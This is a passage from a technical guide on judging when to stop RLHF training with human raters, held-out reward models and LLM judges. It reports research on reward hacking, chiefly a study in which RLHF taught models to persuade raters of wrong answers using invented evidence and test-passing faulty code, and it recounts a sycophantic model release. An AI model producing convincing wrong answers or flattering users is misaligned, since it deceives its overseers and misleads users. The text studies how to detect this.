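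Some items should go to several raters. Ziegler and colleagues sent 5% of their queries to five labellers each. Stiennon and colleagues drew 10% to 20% of each labeller's questions from a shared pool, partly to find weak labellers and partly to show people where they disagreed.

A run can last for weeks, and raters' standards may change during it. To check for this, Stiennon and colleagues had labellers compare a supervised model's summaries with human-written ones in most batches. Both sources stayed fixed, so any change in the win rate beyond chance had to come from the labellers. They found little change. This check takes little effort and is close to essential for a team deciding when to stop, because labellers becoming stricter would look just like a policy getting worse.

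The effect of length on the win rate needs a separate check. Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicted which summary people preferred from the policies that wrote the pair and the logarithm of the ratio of the summaries' lengths. They set that logarithm to zero to estimate the win rate at equal length, which lowered their larger policy's win rate from 70% to 65%. The adjusted rate isn't always the better measure, since some responses are longer for good reason. But if the raw win rate is still rising after the adjusted one has stopped, the recent gains come mostly from longer responses.

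### Time and money

Evaluating a checkpoint as Ziegler and colleagues did, with three judgements on each of 1,024 prompts, takes 3,072 judgements. Wen and colleagues gave raters three minutes to check an answer about a long passage, and paid $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for an incorrect one. At those rates, one checkpoint takes about 154 hours of work and costs between $4,600 and $9,200, excluding recruitment, training and platform fees. Twenty checkpoints would cost $92,000 to $184,000. If raters had to check programs instead, at ten minutes each, one checkpoint would take 512 hours.

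The delay is less of a problem than the price. Split among 35 raters, 154 hours is about four and a half hours each, so a panel that is ready can return a result within a day. Ziegler and colleagues had more trouble because they needed labels continuously. They often noticed a drop in label quality only after a run had finished, and they recommended collecting labels in batches instead. Batches suit a stopping decision well because the team can continue the run while the panel works and go back to an earlier checkpoint if the result is bad.

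### Convincing answers that are wrong

Everything so far depends on raters preferring better answers, apart from some noise and a few correctable habits. Reinforcement learning may make that less true. A policy rewarded for answers people approve of can increase its reward by being right more often or by being more convincing when it is wrong. A panel can't easily tell which has happened, since both raise its approval.

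In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training produces a model that misleads people without anyone intending it. They used two tasks with known answers so that they could score the raters as well as the policy.

In the reading task, the policy saw a passage of about 5,000 tokens and a question with two possible answers. It chose one and argued for it. Raters could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, the policy wrote a Python solution to a hard algorithmic problem, and raters had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could write test cases and run the program. The reading panel had 35 experienced readers hired online, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and the programming panel had ten students of computer science or electronic engineering.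 The panels judged 250 questions per task without knowing whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of arguments in the same task, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers. For the programming task, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. Raters in a pilot study had typically written two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests in the dataset.

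| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. With the task-specific reward, the raters ended up less accurate than chance on a two-option question.

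Raters worked about as hard on the trained model's outputs as on the initial model's. In the reading task they used the full three minutes for both, and in programming they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of raters, depending on the setup, so a few gullible people don't explain the result. Errors rose because training had changed the outputs. The model's arguments for wrong answers, which had often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence, became consistent, and their invented evidence was plausible. Its wrong programs used fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters gave up reading them and relied on tests. In one case the trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 27% of the dataset's full set, against 58% for the initial model's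 program.

For a stopping decision, the danger is that the panel's score can rise while quality falls. If c is the share of correct answers, t the share of correct answers that raters approve and f the share of wrong ones they approve, then

approval = c t + (1 − c) f

Suppose that 50% of answers are correct (c), and that raters approve 80% of correct answers (t) and 30% of incorrect ones (f). These values are invented, though f is close to the programming panel's starting rate. Overall approval is then 55%. If correctness falls to 40% while f rises to 48%, as it did in the experiment, approval rises to 61%. The panel would recommend the worse checkpoint, and adding raters would only increase confidence in that recommendation.

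Held-out labellers remove only the habits of particular people. A reward model trained on human comparisons also learns weaknesses that people have in common, and a new panel shares them. A hurried human panel can therefore be a poor gold signal by the earlier test, which is that its errors should differ from those of the training reward.

The experiment tested only policies with 7 billion parameters, and the reading and programming panels each worked under a single time limit. The researchers also compared the models only before and after training, so the results don't show when during a run the raters began to go wrong, or whether true quality had peaked earlier. When Wen and colleagues trained against the known correct answers instead, correctness improved and the remaining wrong answers misled people far less often. Flaws in the reward, and apparently not reinforcement learning itself,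 made the policies misleading.

### What can be done about it

**More time.** The correct answers to the dataset's reading questions came from groups of three to five people working without a time limit. So it's quite likely that three minutes was too short and that a slower panel would have done better, but Wen and colleagues didn't test one. Giving extra time only to the people who label the training data isn't enough. The task-specific reward model learned from judges who had no time limit, yet the raters' error rate rose more with that reward than with the general one.

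A tool helps raters to the extent that it runs checks the policy hasn't learned to pass. The programmers in the study by Wen and colleagues could run the code, yet their error rate rose by 14 points. They wrote only a few simple tests, which the policy had learned to pass, while the dataset averages 34 tests per problem. Other research gives raters a model's critique of the answer or a debate between two models, but Wen and colleagues point out that most of this work hasn't measured whether such help catches subtle, misleading errors. They also tried an automatic detector that reads a model's internal activations. It had been almost perfect on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it was little better than guessing on the misleading policy from their own study.

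Wen and colleagues treat the combined judgement of several experts without a time limit as the nearest thing to the truth, but as too expensive for large-scale training or evaluation. Deciding when to stop a run requires less expert time. If a few specialists each spend an hour on a small sample from three or four candidate checkpoints, they can't trace the whole curve, but they may catch a late checkpoint whose answers have become more persuasive without becoming better. Wen and colleagues didn't compare raters of different ability, so the size of the benefit from using experts is unknown.

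The most direct defence against rater error is to measure it using prompts with known answers. The team mixes these prompts in with the others, lets each checkpoint respond, and records how often the panel approves a wrong response. If that rate is steady across checkpoints, a rising win rate is easier to believe. If it jumps, the win rate on the other prompts is suspect too. Known answers exist for arithmetic and for facts in a passage but rarely for tact or good advice, so this check could miss a policy that learns to flatter when giving advice while staying honest on factual questions.

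### The GPT-4o release of April 2025

Several kinds of human evaluation failed to stop OpenAI from releasing a sycophantic model in April 2025. On 24 and 25 April, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The update was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI started to withdraw it on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update came to be released.

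The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately. One was a new training reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give to answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Before release, the company had three kinds of evidence about general behaviour:

- Its offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test prompts, generally looked good. None of the evaluations used in release decisions measured sycophancy.
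- In A/B tests, which gave the new model to a small share of users, people seemed to like it. These tests track ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage.
- Some of the expert testers, who spend a long time talking to each candidate model, reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later called the release the wrong decision. The blogger Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was letting the automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the testers.

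The A/B tests were also less independent of training than the testers' judgements. They relied partly on thumbs ratings, which the update had trained the model to earn, so even with entirely new users they repeated a judgement that training had already optimised. The testers, who knew how the model was meant to behave, judged whether a long conversation felt right. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A panel that judges one response at a time has the same limitation.

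OpenAI has since said it will treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also added sycophancy to its release evaluations, promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, and planned an optional early-testing phase for some releases.

The account doesn't include how often testers had felt uneasy about an update that turned out to be fine, so nobody can work out how many good releases a tester's veto would delay. But a false alarm does much less harm during a training run. The team can hold the disputed checkpoint, ask the testers for the conversations that bothered them, and have new raters look for the same fault in an earlier checkpoint. That might have taken OpenAI a few days, about as long as the faulty model was live.

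## Using a held-out reward model

A held-out reward model learns from comparisons, as the training reward model does, but plays no part in rewarding the policy. It needs only one pass over each response, so a team can score thousands of responses at every checkpoint. This is much cheaper than using a human panel, which takes hours of work and costs thousands of dollars per checkpoint.

A held-out reward model closely resembles the training reward model it is supposed to check. Both learn from human comparisons, often made by the same people, and both usually start from a pretrained language model. They are therefore likely to share errors, so the held-out model's value depends on how it differs from the training model.

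### Three ways to make it different

**Separate comparisons.** The cheapest way to get a held-out reward model is to split the comparisons in half and train one reward model on each half. One model is used to train the policy, and the other provides the gold signal. Any set of comparisons contains accidents, such as careless labels or a few prompts where the better answer happened to include a web link. The policy may exploit the accidents in the training half, but the gold half contains different ones. Both halves still come from the same labellers, who followed the same instructions and read the same kinds of response. If those labellers favoured long answers, both models will score them too highly. Splitting the comparisons also leaves each model with only half the data.

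A larger reward model avoids the errors that a small one makes because it can't represent the preferences well enough. Larger models also seem to extrapolate better, judging by the later peaks that Gao and colleagues found. But a larger model trained on the same labels learns the labellers' habits at least as well as a smaller one.

**Other data and another base model.** A team can train the held-out model on comparisons from other people, starting from another developer's pretrained model. This removes the quirks of one group of labellers and one pretraining run, and leaves the preferences that most people share. But the other comparisons may cover different tasks, or the other labellers may have favoured different qualities, and the resulting errors can make an independent gold model too inaccurate to use. When Meta tested two open reward models on its helpfulness comparisons for *Llama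 2* (2023), they picked the preferred response 52.8% and 53.8% of the time, compared with 63.2% for Meta's own helpfulness model and 50% for guessing.

### Splitting the comparisons

Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known split. The team divided about 140,000 comparisons of chat responses into two halves and trained reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, on each half. They called one set the train models and the other the test models. In one experiment, policies of all seven sizes trained against the same 52-billion-parameter train model. In another, each policy trained against a train model of its own size. All seven test models scored every policy throughout training.

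The train and test reward models gave similar scores early on, but their scores later diverged. With the 52-billion-parameter models, this happened after about 150,000 training samples, and from then on the train model gave the higher score. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones. Policies trained against small reward models eventually got low scores from the largest one.

What a team should do about such a gap is less obvious. The two scores can be written as

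training score = quality + shared error + private error A

gold score = quality + shared error + private error B

RLHF training raises everything that contributes to the training reward model's score, including errors specific to that model. There is no particular reason for the held-out model's own errors to change, so a gap opens between the two scores. Errors that both models share cancel out of this gap, so it can look the same whether the policy is improving or exploiting a shared error.

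A gap between the halves therefore measures only the error that the two reward models don't share. To the extent that this error is random noise, the gap gives little reason to stop. A fall in the gold score is a much better reason. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) summarizes Bai and colleagues' earlier experiment, reporting that the policy improved on both scores while the gap opened.

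Bai and colleagues warn that their experiments are not conclusive, because the train and test models may fail in the same way. Another limitation is that they capped responses at 32 tokens in these runs, compared with 128 elsewhere in the paper. This gave the policy little room to exploit a preference for long answers, which is one of the most common errors that the two models would share.

Reward models also become less accurate on better responses. A later Anthropic reward model agreed with labellers on 74% of comparisons between responses from the initial model, 70% between responses that a reward model had picked as the best of several samples, and 67% between responses from policies trained with RLHF. The gold model is therefore least accurate late in the run, when the team is deciding whether to stop.

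### Llama 2's check

Meta trained five RLHF versions of its Llama 2 chat model, using reward models for helpfulness and safety that it kept updating as new comparisons arrived. To choose among candidate models at each stage, the developers looked first at scores from their latest reward models, and had people judge only the major versions. They were concerned about Goodhart's law, so they also scored the models with a more general reward model trained on a variety of open datasets.

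*Llama 2* reports no divergence between the two and suggests that regularly updating the reward models may have helped. Its two-sentence account gives no figures, so a reader can't tell how small a divergence the check would have caught.

The check was also not fully independent, because Meta had mixed open datasets into the training data for its own reward models, partly in the hope of preventing reward hacking. Meta trained the helpfulness model on all its helpfulness comparisons plus an equal amount of other data, drawn from its safety comparisons and the open datasets. Any bias in those open comparisons could have entered both Meta's own reward models and the held-out one.

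The developers found at least one regression by examining outputs instead. The third version was worse than its predecessors at writing rhyming verse. They traced the problem to training only on samples from the previous version, and fixed it by adding back the best samples from earlier versions. Rhyming is a small part of what a chatbot does, so the regression might barely have lowered the average score, even with an accurate gold model.

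### Why a bigger model is not an independent one

Many experiments on over-optimisation use a large reward model as the gold signal for small ones, but they don't show that size is sufficient protection. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, the large model's scores were treated as the truth, so the results can't show whether a large reward model's scores would fall when a policy starts to displease people. Gao and colleagues also warn that their setting may not transfer to real runs because reward models may be substantially correlated.

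Eisenstein and colleagues at Google measured that correlation. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each model five times on the same comparisons, again changing only the seed, which gave 25 reward models per task at each size. Within each group of 25, accuracy on held-out comparisons typically varied by about a percentage point or less.

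Optimisation exposed differences between the reward models that the held-out comparisons had not. The researchers had one reward model choose the best of n responses and the others score its choices. Reward models from a different pretraining run gave those choices significantly lower scores than reward models from the same run, and the gap persisted at the larger sizes. Two reward models from different runs disagreed on the best of 16 responses more than half the time, on both summarisation and chat. Agreement also fell as RLHF went on. So a gold model that shares the training reward model's base will overrate what the policy has learned to do.

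Their evaluation tested size more directly by using T5-XXL, a model with about 11 billion parameters, as the gold reward model. It was trained on the same comparisons as the smaller models. It was clearly more accurate at judging summaries (79.5% against 71.4% for the next size down) but only slightly more accurate on chat (71.5% against 69.2%). The researchers also prompted PaLM-2, a general language model that had never seen those comparisons, to judge the same policies. Its judgments showed more over-optimisation after RLHF, with win rates falling as KL distance grew. The researchers concluded that a gold model trained on the same preference data can overestimate how well a policy is doing.

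PaLM-2 can also be wrong, so the comparison doesn't establish which of the two was right about any particular policy. But if two gold signals disagree about whether quality is falling, the one that learned from the same labels as the training reward deserves less weight.

### Ensembles

If reward models make different mistakes, it makes sense to combine several in an ensemble. Each model scores every response, and the simplest way to aggregate the scores is to take their mean. More cautious methods take the lowest score or subtract a penalty when the models disagree.

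How much averaging helps depends on how correlated the errors are. If each of k reward models has an error with variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the average error is

σ² (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

Averaging five models cuts the error variance to 0.2σ² if their errors are independent, but only to 0.68σ² if the errors have a correlation of 0.6. At that correlation, no number of models gets the variance below 0.6σ². *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble grows, the policy trained on it approaches the one that is best for the members' average reward, including any bias they share.

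Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) reported the more optimistic experiment in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They followed the design of Gao and colleagues with open models: a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, ensembles of five reward models that differed only in their seed, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model that labelled the comparisons. In some runs, they also flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among people.

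With best-of-n and 44-million-parameter reward models, ensembles raised the final gold score above that of a single reward model by about 30% when labels were clean and about 75% when they were noisy. The cautious rules showed no over-optimisation up to n = 12,500. The plain mean did over-optimise when labels were noisy, since one member that badly overrates a response can pull up the average. With PPO, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but needed a small KL penalty to eliminate it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which reduced performance considerably.

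Eisenstein and colleagues used real human comparisons and were less encouraged. Ensembles did beat single models. On summarisation, the best-of-n choices of a typical single 3-billion-parameter reward model beat the initial policy 85.3% of the time. An ensemble that differed only in fine-tuning seeds reached 87.3%, and one with different pretraining runs reached 90%. Yet after RLHF the policies had still learned tricks that every member of the ensemble rewarded:

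- Chat policies wrote about half their answers as lists, although only about 8% of the responses in the comparisons were lists.
- Summaries doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the post.
- Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer claims that can be wrong.

This is probably because ensemble members score borderline cases differently but extrapolate the same way when responses are far from anything in the training comparisons. RLHF moves the policy toward producing such responses.

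The choice of gold signal probably explains some of the difference between the two papers. Coste and colleagues treat the gold model's score as the true measure of quality, so any bias that the gold model shares with the ensemble counts as quality. Human labels and an outside judge are more likely to reveal such a bias.

An ensemble of reward models from one base is therefore only slightly better than a single gold model for deciding when to stop. Two or three models from different developers should help more than five seeds of the same model, although neither experiment tested this.

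### What benchmark accuracy predicts

Reward models are usually compared by their accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of responses with known preferences. Accuracy is an unreliable predictor of how a reward model behaves under optimisation, so the top scorer may not be the best choice of gold model.

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) trained ten reward models on data with different shares of flipped labels. Each served as the gold model for the other nine, giving 90 pairs of gold model and training reward. The study compared each training reward's accuracy on RewardBench, a widely used benchmark, with how much of the possible gold improvement the policy achieved. The rank correlation was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Accuracy is therefore useful for ruling out bad reward models, but models with similar accuracy could still lead to very different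 policies. Under heavy best-of-n sampling, the gold score barely fell with one choice of gold model but fell clearly for nearly every training reward with another.

Real reward models differ in more ways than the share of flipped labels, and there the link can vanish. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, studied 14 open reward models on mathematics problems, where correctness can stand in for preference. They fitted curves to the gold score f and the training score g under best-of-n, and defined the degree of over-optimisation as the area between the curves divided by the area under the gold curve:

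γ = ∫ |f − g| dx / ∫ f dx

where x is the square root of KL distance. They then checked how well 16 benchmark designs predicted γ. A design like the maths part of RewardBench, which pairs human-written solutions with wrong answers from a raw GPT-4, explained at most about 3% of the variation. A design that compared three correct with three incorrect solutions, all drawn from a variety of models, explained 84% to 94%.

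The weak design let a reward model score well just by recognising whether a human or a machine had written the answer, because human solutions averaged 219 tokens and machine-written ones 407. Kim and colleagues also warn against treating γ as the goal, because the designs that best predicted γ were not the best at predicting how the trained policies performed.

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, went furthest in checking benchmarks against human judgments. They trained versions of one language model with different reward models, released them on Chatbot Arena and collected 12,190 human votes. Among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after RLHF. The benchmark they propose instead, Preference Proxy Evaluations, contains 16,038 human preferences between responses from 20 models. It also has 2,555 prompts,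 each with 32 responses that a program can check for correctness.

The second part can be used to test for over-optimisation with little compute. The reward model scores sets of 1, 2 and so on up to 32 responses, and the researchers plot how often the top-scoring response is correct. If the curve rises and then falls, the reward model is vulnerable to over-optimisation, as many were on a set of programming problems. The best of 32 is only about 2.5 nats from the initial policy in KL divergence, so passing this test is weak evidence that a reward model will withstand a long PPO run, but failing it is a bad sign.

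Their results also show that an average can hide a serious weakness. One 7-billion-parameter reward model, InternLM2, scored the correct answer higher in 73% of pairs on competition mathematics but only 44% on programming, which is worse than guessing. *CriticHack* (2026) found the same problem in robotics, where a visual reward model's overall accuracy hid failures on the cases that optimisation made more common.

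Evidence from newer benchmarks is mixed. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a harder test, from mostly unpublished user prompts, with one good response among four. Its scores correlated strongly with best-of-n results and were of some help for PPO. But *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found a negative correlation between accuracy on that benchmark and the improvement that reward models produced in training. Accuracy on prompts from the training set predicted that improvement much better. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) likewise reports better predictions from a benchmark tailored to individual users' preferences. A team vetting a candidate should therefore use its own prompts.

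### Vetting a gold model

All of these studies evaluate reward models for use in training, but a gold model serves a different purpose. Malik and colleagues found that a training reward model should come from the same family of models as the policy, because results can otherwise get much worse. For a gold model, a different family is an advantage because the model is less likely to share the training reward's errors. A team with two good reward models can therefore train on the one related to its policy and keep the other as gold.

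A gold model mainly has to be right where the training reward model is wrong. A team can test a candidate by measuring how often both models are wrong on the same human-labelled pairs. Suppose each model is 70% accurate. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 30% × 30% = 9% of pairs. If both are wrong on 25%, the candidate corrects few of the training reward model's mistakes. Some overlap is unavoidable because all models tend to get hard or mislabelled pairs wrong, so the shared error rate is most useful for comparing two candidates.

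The pairs should include heavily optimised responses, which ordinary test sets lack. Before the run, the team can sample, say, 1,000 responses to each of a few hundred prompts and keep the one the training reward model scores highest. People then compare each of these with the best of 10 responses to the same prompt. If people prefer the best of 10 on some kinds of prompt but the candidate doesn't score it higher, the team has found an error that both reward models share. Wen, Lou and colleagues found that, for PPO, accuracy was most predictive when the preferred response ranked near the top and the rejected one in the middle, which offers some support for testing on strong responses.

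### Scoring checkpoints

Raw scores from two reward models can't be compared directly. Each model's zero point is arbitrary, and one model may spread its scores twice as widely as the other. If the training score rises by 2 and the gold score by 1, the models may agree perfectly. Bai and colleagues corrected for the zero point by subtracting each model's average score on several thousand held-out samples. Gao and colleagues standardised the gold scores and rescaled the training scores so that the preference probabilities they implied fitted the gold model's as closely as possible.

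A simple version for most teams is

standardised score = (score − m) / s

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of that model's scores on the initial policy's responses. Both numbers must stay fixed for the whole run. Recomputing them at each checkpoint would set every average to zero and erase the curve. For the same reason, a team that standardises rewards within each training batch should also log the raw scores. Standardising with fixed numbers changes the apparent size of the proxy-gold gap but can't move the gold peak.

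Every checkpoint should answer the same prompts. A reward model is trained on comparisons between two responses to the same prompt, so adding a constant to all its scores for that prompt would fit the data equally well, as Eisenstein and colleagues point out. These constants cancel when the team compares checkpoints on the same prompts, but with a fresh sample the gold score may rise just because the new prompts have higher constants. The constants also inflate the standard deviation, so it is better to estimate s from several responses to each prompt.

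The prompts should also resemble real use. When Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers compare checkpoints, the crowdworkers reported much smaller gains than the reward model had predicted. Much of the gap arose because the reward model had scored single replies to existing conversations, while the crowdworkers held whole conversations with the policies.

The gold model's weights have to stay frozen too. If a team retrains it midway, as Meta did with its training reward models, a peak or drop in the scores may come from the new model rather than the policy. Saving every checkpoint's responses lets a replacement model rescore the whole run. It also lets the team break the scores down by type of prompt, which gives it a better chance of noticing that the policy has become worse at one type, such as poems that should rhyme. Sampling temperature and the limit on response length should also stay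 the same throughout the run.

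## Using independent LLM judges

An LLM judge needs only instructions to score responses, whereas a held-out reward model must first be trained on thousands of human comparisons. The judge can also grade a response criterion by criterion and give a reason for each verdict, which makes its mistakes easier to find than those of a reward model that outputs a single number.

Teams that train on rubric rewards now often use two judges. A cheap judge supplies the training reward, and a stronger judge from another developer supplies the gold signal. The procedure is simple:

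1. Before the run, the team fixes a set of test prompts, the judges' instructions and the exact version of each judge.
2. During training, the cheap judge scores every response the policy writes.
3. Every 20 to 50 steps, the current checkpoint answers the test prompts, and both judges grade the same answers.
4. The team plots both scores and looks for the point where the gold score stops rising.

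Because both judges grade the same answers, a difference between their scores can't come from the prompts or from sampling.

### What the judge sees

In the experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, a judge receives the prompt, the response and the whole rubric in one message. For each criterion, it writes a short explanation and then marks the criterion as met or unmet. The instructions settle some cases that judges might otherwise mark differently. A response must satisfy every part of a multi-part criterion, but if a criterion lists examples after "such as", one example is enough. The training judge and the gold judges get identical instructions. Grading each criterion in a separate call changed agreement with medical experts by less than 1.5 points, so the cheaper single call seems adequate.

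A gold judge that grades by the training rubric can't detect anything the rubric leaves out. Yang and colleagues reduced this problem by testing on other benchmarks, whose rubrics share no criteria with the training rubrics. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) separates judging from the rubric more completely. Its judges see the question, a reference answer and the response, but no rubric, and score the response from 1 to 10. Whether the judges use the rubric can reverse the result. In one of Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, the gold judges preferred the trained policy when they graded with the rubric, but preferred the initial model when they graded without it.

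### Order, length and formatting

When a judge compares two responses, their order can affect the verdict. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on pairs of answers that people had already compared. They showed each pair in both orders and measured how far the win rate of the answer shown first was from 50%. The deviation ranged from 0.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Models from the same developer can differ widely, as Gemini 2.5 Flash deviated by 12.5 points. Repeating the same question doesn't expose the bias, since Qwen 3 8B gave almost perfectly repeatable verdicts despite having the largest deviation.

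The direction of position bias can change. In *BayesJudge* (2026), GPT-4o-mini mostly favoured the second answer when judging summaries. It chose the second position in both orderings for 273 of the 329 pairs where the order affected its verdict. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a small study, the same model favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. A team therefore can't measure the bias once and subtract it.

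The standard remedy is to ask the judge about each pair twice, swapping the order of the responses, and average the verdicts. If going first raises a response's chance of winning by 10 points and going second lowers it by 10, the two errors cancel. But if the judge picks the same position both times, the pair becomes a tie and gives no information. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini did this on 78.7% of the pairs in one dataset of long texts. In tests by Norman and colleagues, swapping the order changed the median judge's verdict on 9% of ordinary pairs and 17% of difficult ones. Responses from two neighbouring checkpoints make a difficult pair. Grading one response at a time against a rubric avoids order effects.

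Length is a more serious concern for a stopping decision, because policies tend to write longer responses as training goes on. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with the weak training judge, responses became 4.1 times as long on medical questions and 2.4 times as long on science questions.

Recent measurements of length bias seem to conflict. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between a judge's verdict and the difference in length between the answers, below 0.011 for all 21 judges. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judges pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long but meant to be no better. Llama 3.3 70B chose the longer answer 44 percentage points more often than the shorter one, and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it 40 points more often. GPT-4o was nearly neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 chose the shorter answer 12 points more often.

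Norman and colleagues had also tested all of these models, so the method must explain much of the difference. A correlation across ordinary pairs mixes the effect of length with every other difference between the answers, while Soumik's test isolates padding. Soumik's test is more relevant because an over-optimised policy is likely to add padding, but it used only 50 pairs to test this.

Formatting had the largest effect in Soumik's tests. Four of the five judges chose an answer in markdown, with headings and lists, over the same content in plain prose by margins of 40 to 76 percentage points. The fifth, GPT-4o, chose it by a margin of 10 points. On a sample of 30 pairs, two people chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average, while the same four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. These four judges apparently favor markdown much more than human readers do.

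A team can control for formatting by having the judge grade each response with and without it. If the gold score is still rising for the formatted responses but not for the plain ones, the recent gains come from formatting. To control for length, the team can apply the regression that Stiennon and colleagues used on human comparisons to the judge's comparisons.

Better instructions also help some judges. Soumik asked judges to mark five qualities and reason step by step before deciding, and showed them each pair in both orders. This raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people by 11.5 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 7.5 points to 71%, the highest in the study. For GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the gains were too small to distinguish from chance.

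A judge should also be tested on the kind of material it will grade. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 in Norman and colleagues' test on ordinary preferences, but twentieth on a benchmark of objectively correct and incorrect answers.

### Judges favour their own family

Language models tend to overrate text that they or related models have written. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured this with criteria a program can check, such as whether a response contains commas. They counted how often each judge marked a failed criterion as met. Some judges did this over 50% more often for their own responses than for those of unrelated models. GPT-5 did it 20 times as often on programming tests, though it was 97% accurate there, so that ratio compares small error rates. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with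 physician-written rubrics, self-preference shifted scores by up to 10 points.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that hiding the author's name from LLM judges removed only about 8% of their bias. The judges seem to favour the writing itself, whether or not its author is named.

This favouritism would harm a stopping decision only if it changed during a run, which could happen because reinforcement learning changes how the policy writes. A judge from the policy's own family might overrate the initial model because of its style, then do so less as the style changes, so that the gold score falls without any loss of quality. Neither study tested judges on successive checkpoints, so this is only a plausible risk, but choosing a judge from another family easily avoids it.

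The gold judge should also be unrelated to the training judge, because the policy learns during the run what the training judge rewards. Yang and colleagues met both conditions by using a policy from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the gold judge.

The judge also has to stay the same for the whole run. Norman and colleagues warn that providers sometimes update hosted models without notice. Providers can also withdraw models, as has since happened to Claude Sonnet 4, the judge used for the main evaluations in *QUBRIC* (2026). A team can use a dated version where one exists and include the same batch of old responses in every grading session. If the average score of that batch shifts, the judge has changed. Setting the judge's temperature to zero also helps by making its output less random. Norman and colleagues cite earlier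 findings that judges repeat their verdict over 95% of the time at temperature 0 but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1.

### A panel of three judges

Mahmoud and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as gold judges. They trained their main policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, four times, on either 12,519 medical or 19,806 science prompts and with either a weak or a strong training judge. They kept all other settings the same.

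They chose the training judges by comparing each candidate's verdicts with the panel's majority verdicts on the initial model's responses. GPT-4o-mini, the weak judge, agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, agreed on 92% in both subjects. Most of the weak judge's errors were false acceptances, especially in science, where it wrongly accepted 19.8% of criteria and wrongly rejected 4.4%.

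The panel itself was compared with medical and science experts on about 3,200 criterion verdicts per subject. The three panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives passes and failures equal weight. The weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. The strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 80.2 and 80.1, about the same as the panel. The panel is clearly a better reference than GPT-4o-mini, but this test gives no reason to trust it over GPT-OSS-120B. The experts graded responses from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, so the test can't show how the panel handles the long responses of an optimised policy.

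In Mahmoud and colleagues' count, a criterion that the training judge marked as met is a false credit only if all three gold judges reject it. This prevents one gold judge's mistaken rejection from adding to the count, and the researchers describe the resulting figures as lower bounds. The rule also excludes any error that the training judge shares with even one gold judge, which could matter here because both training judges and GPT-5.4 come from OpenAI.

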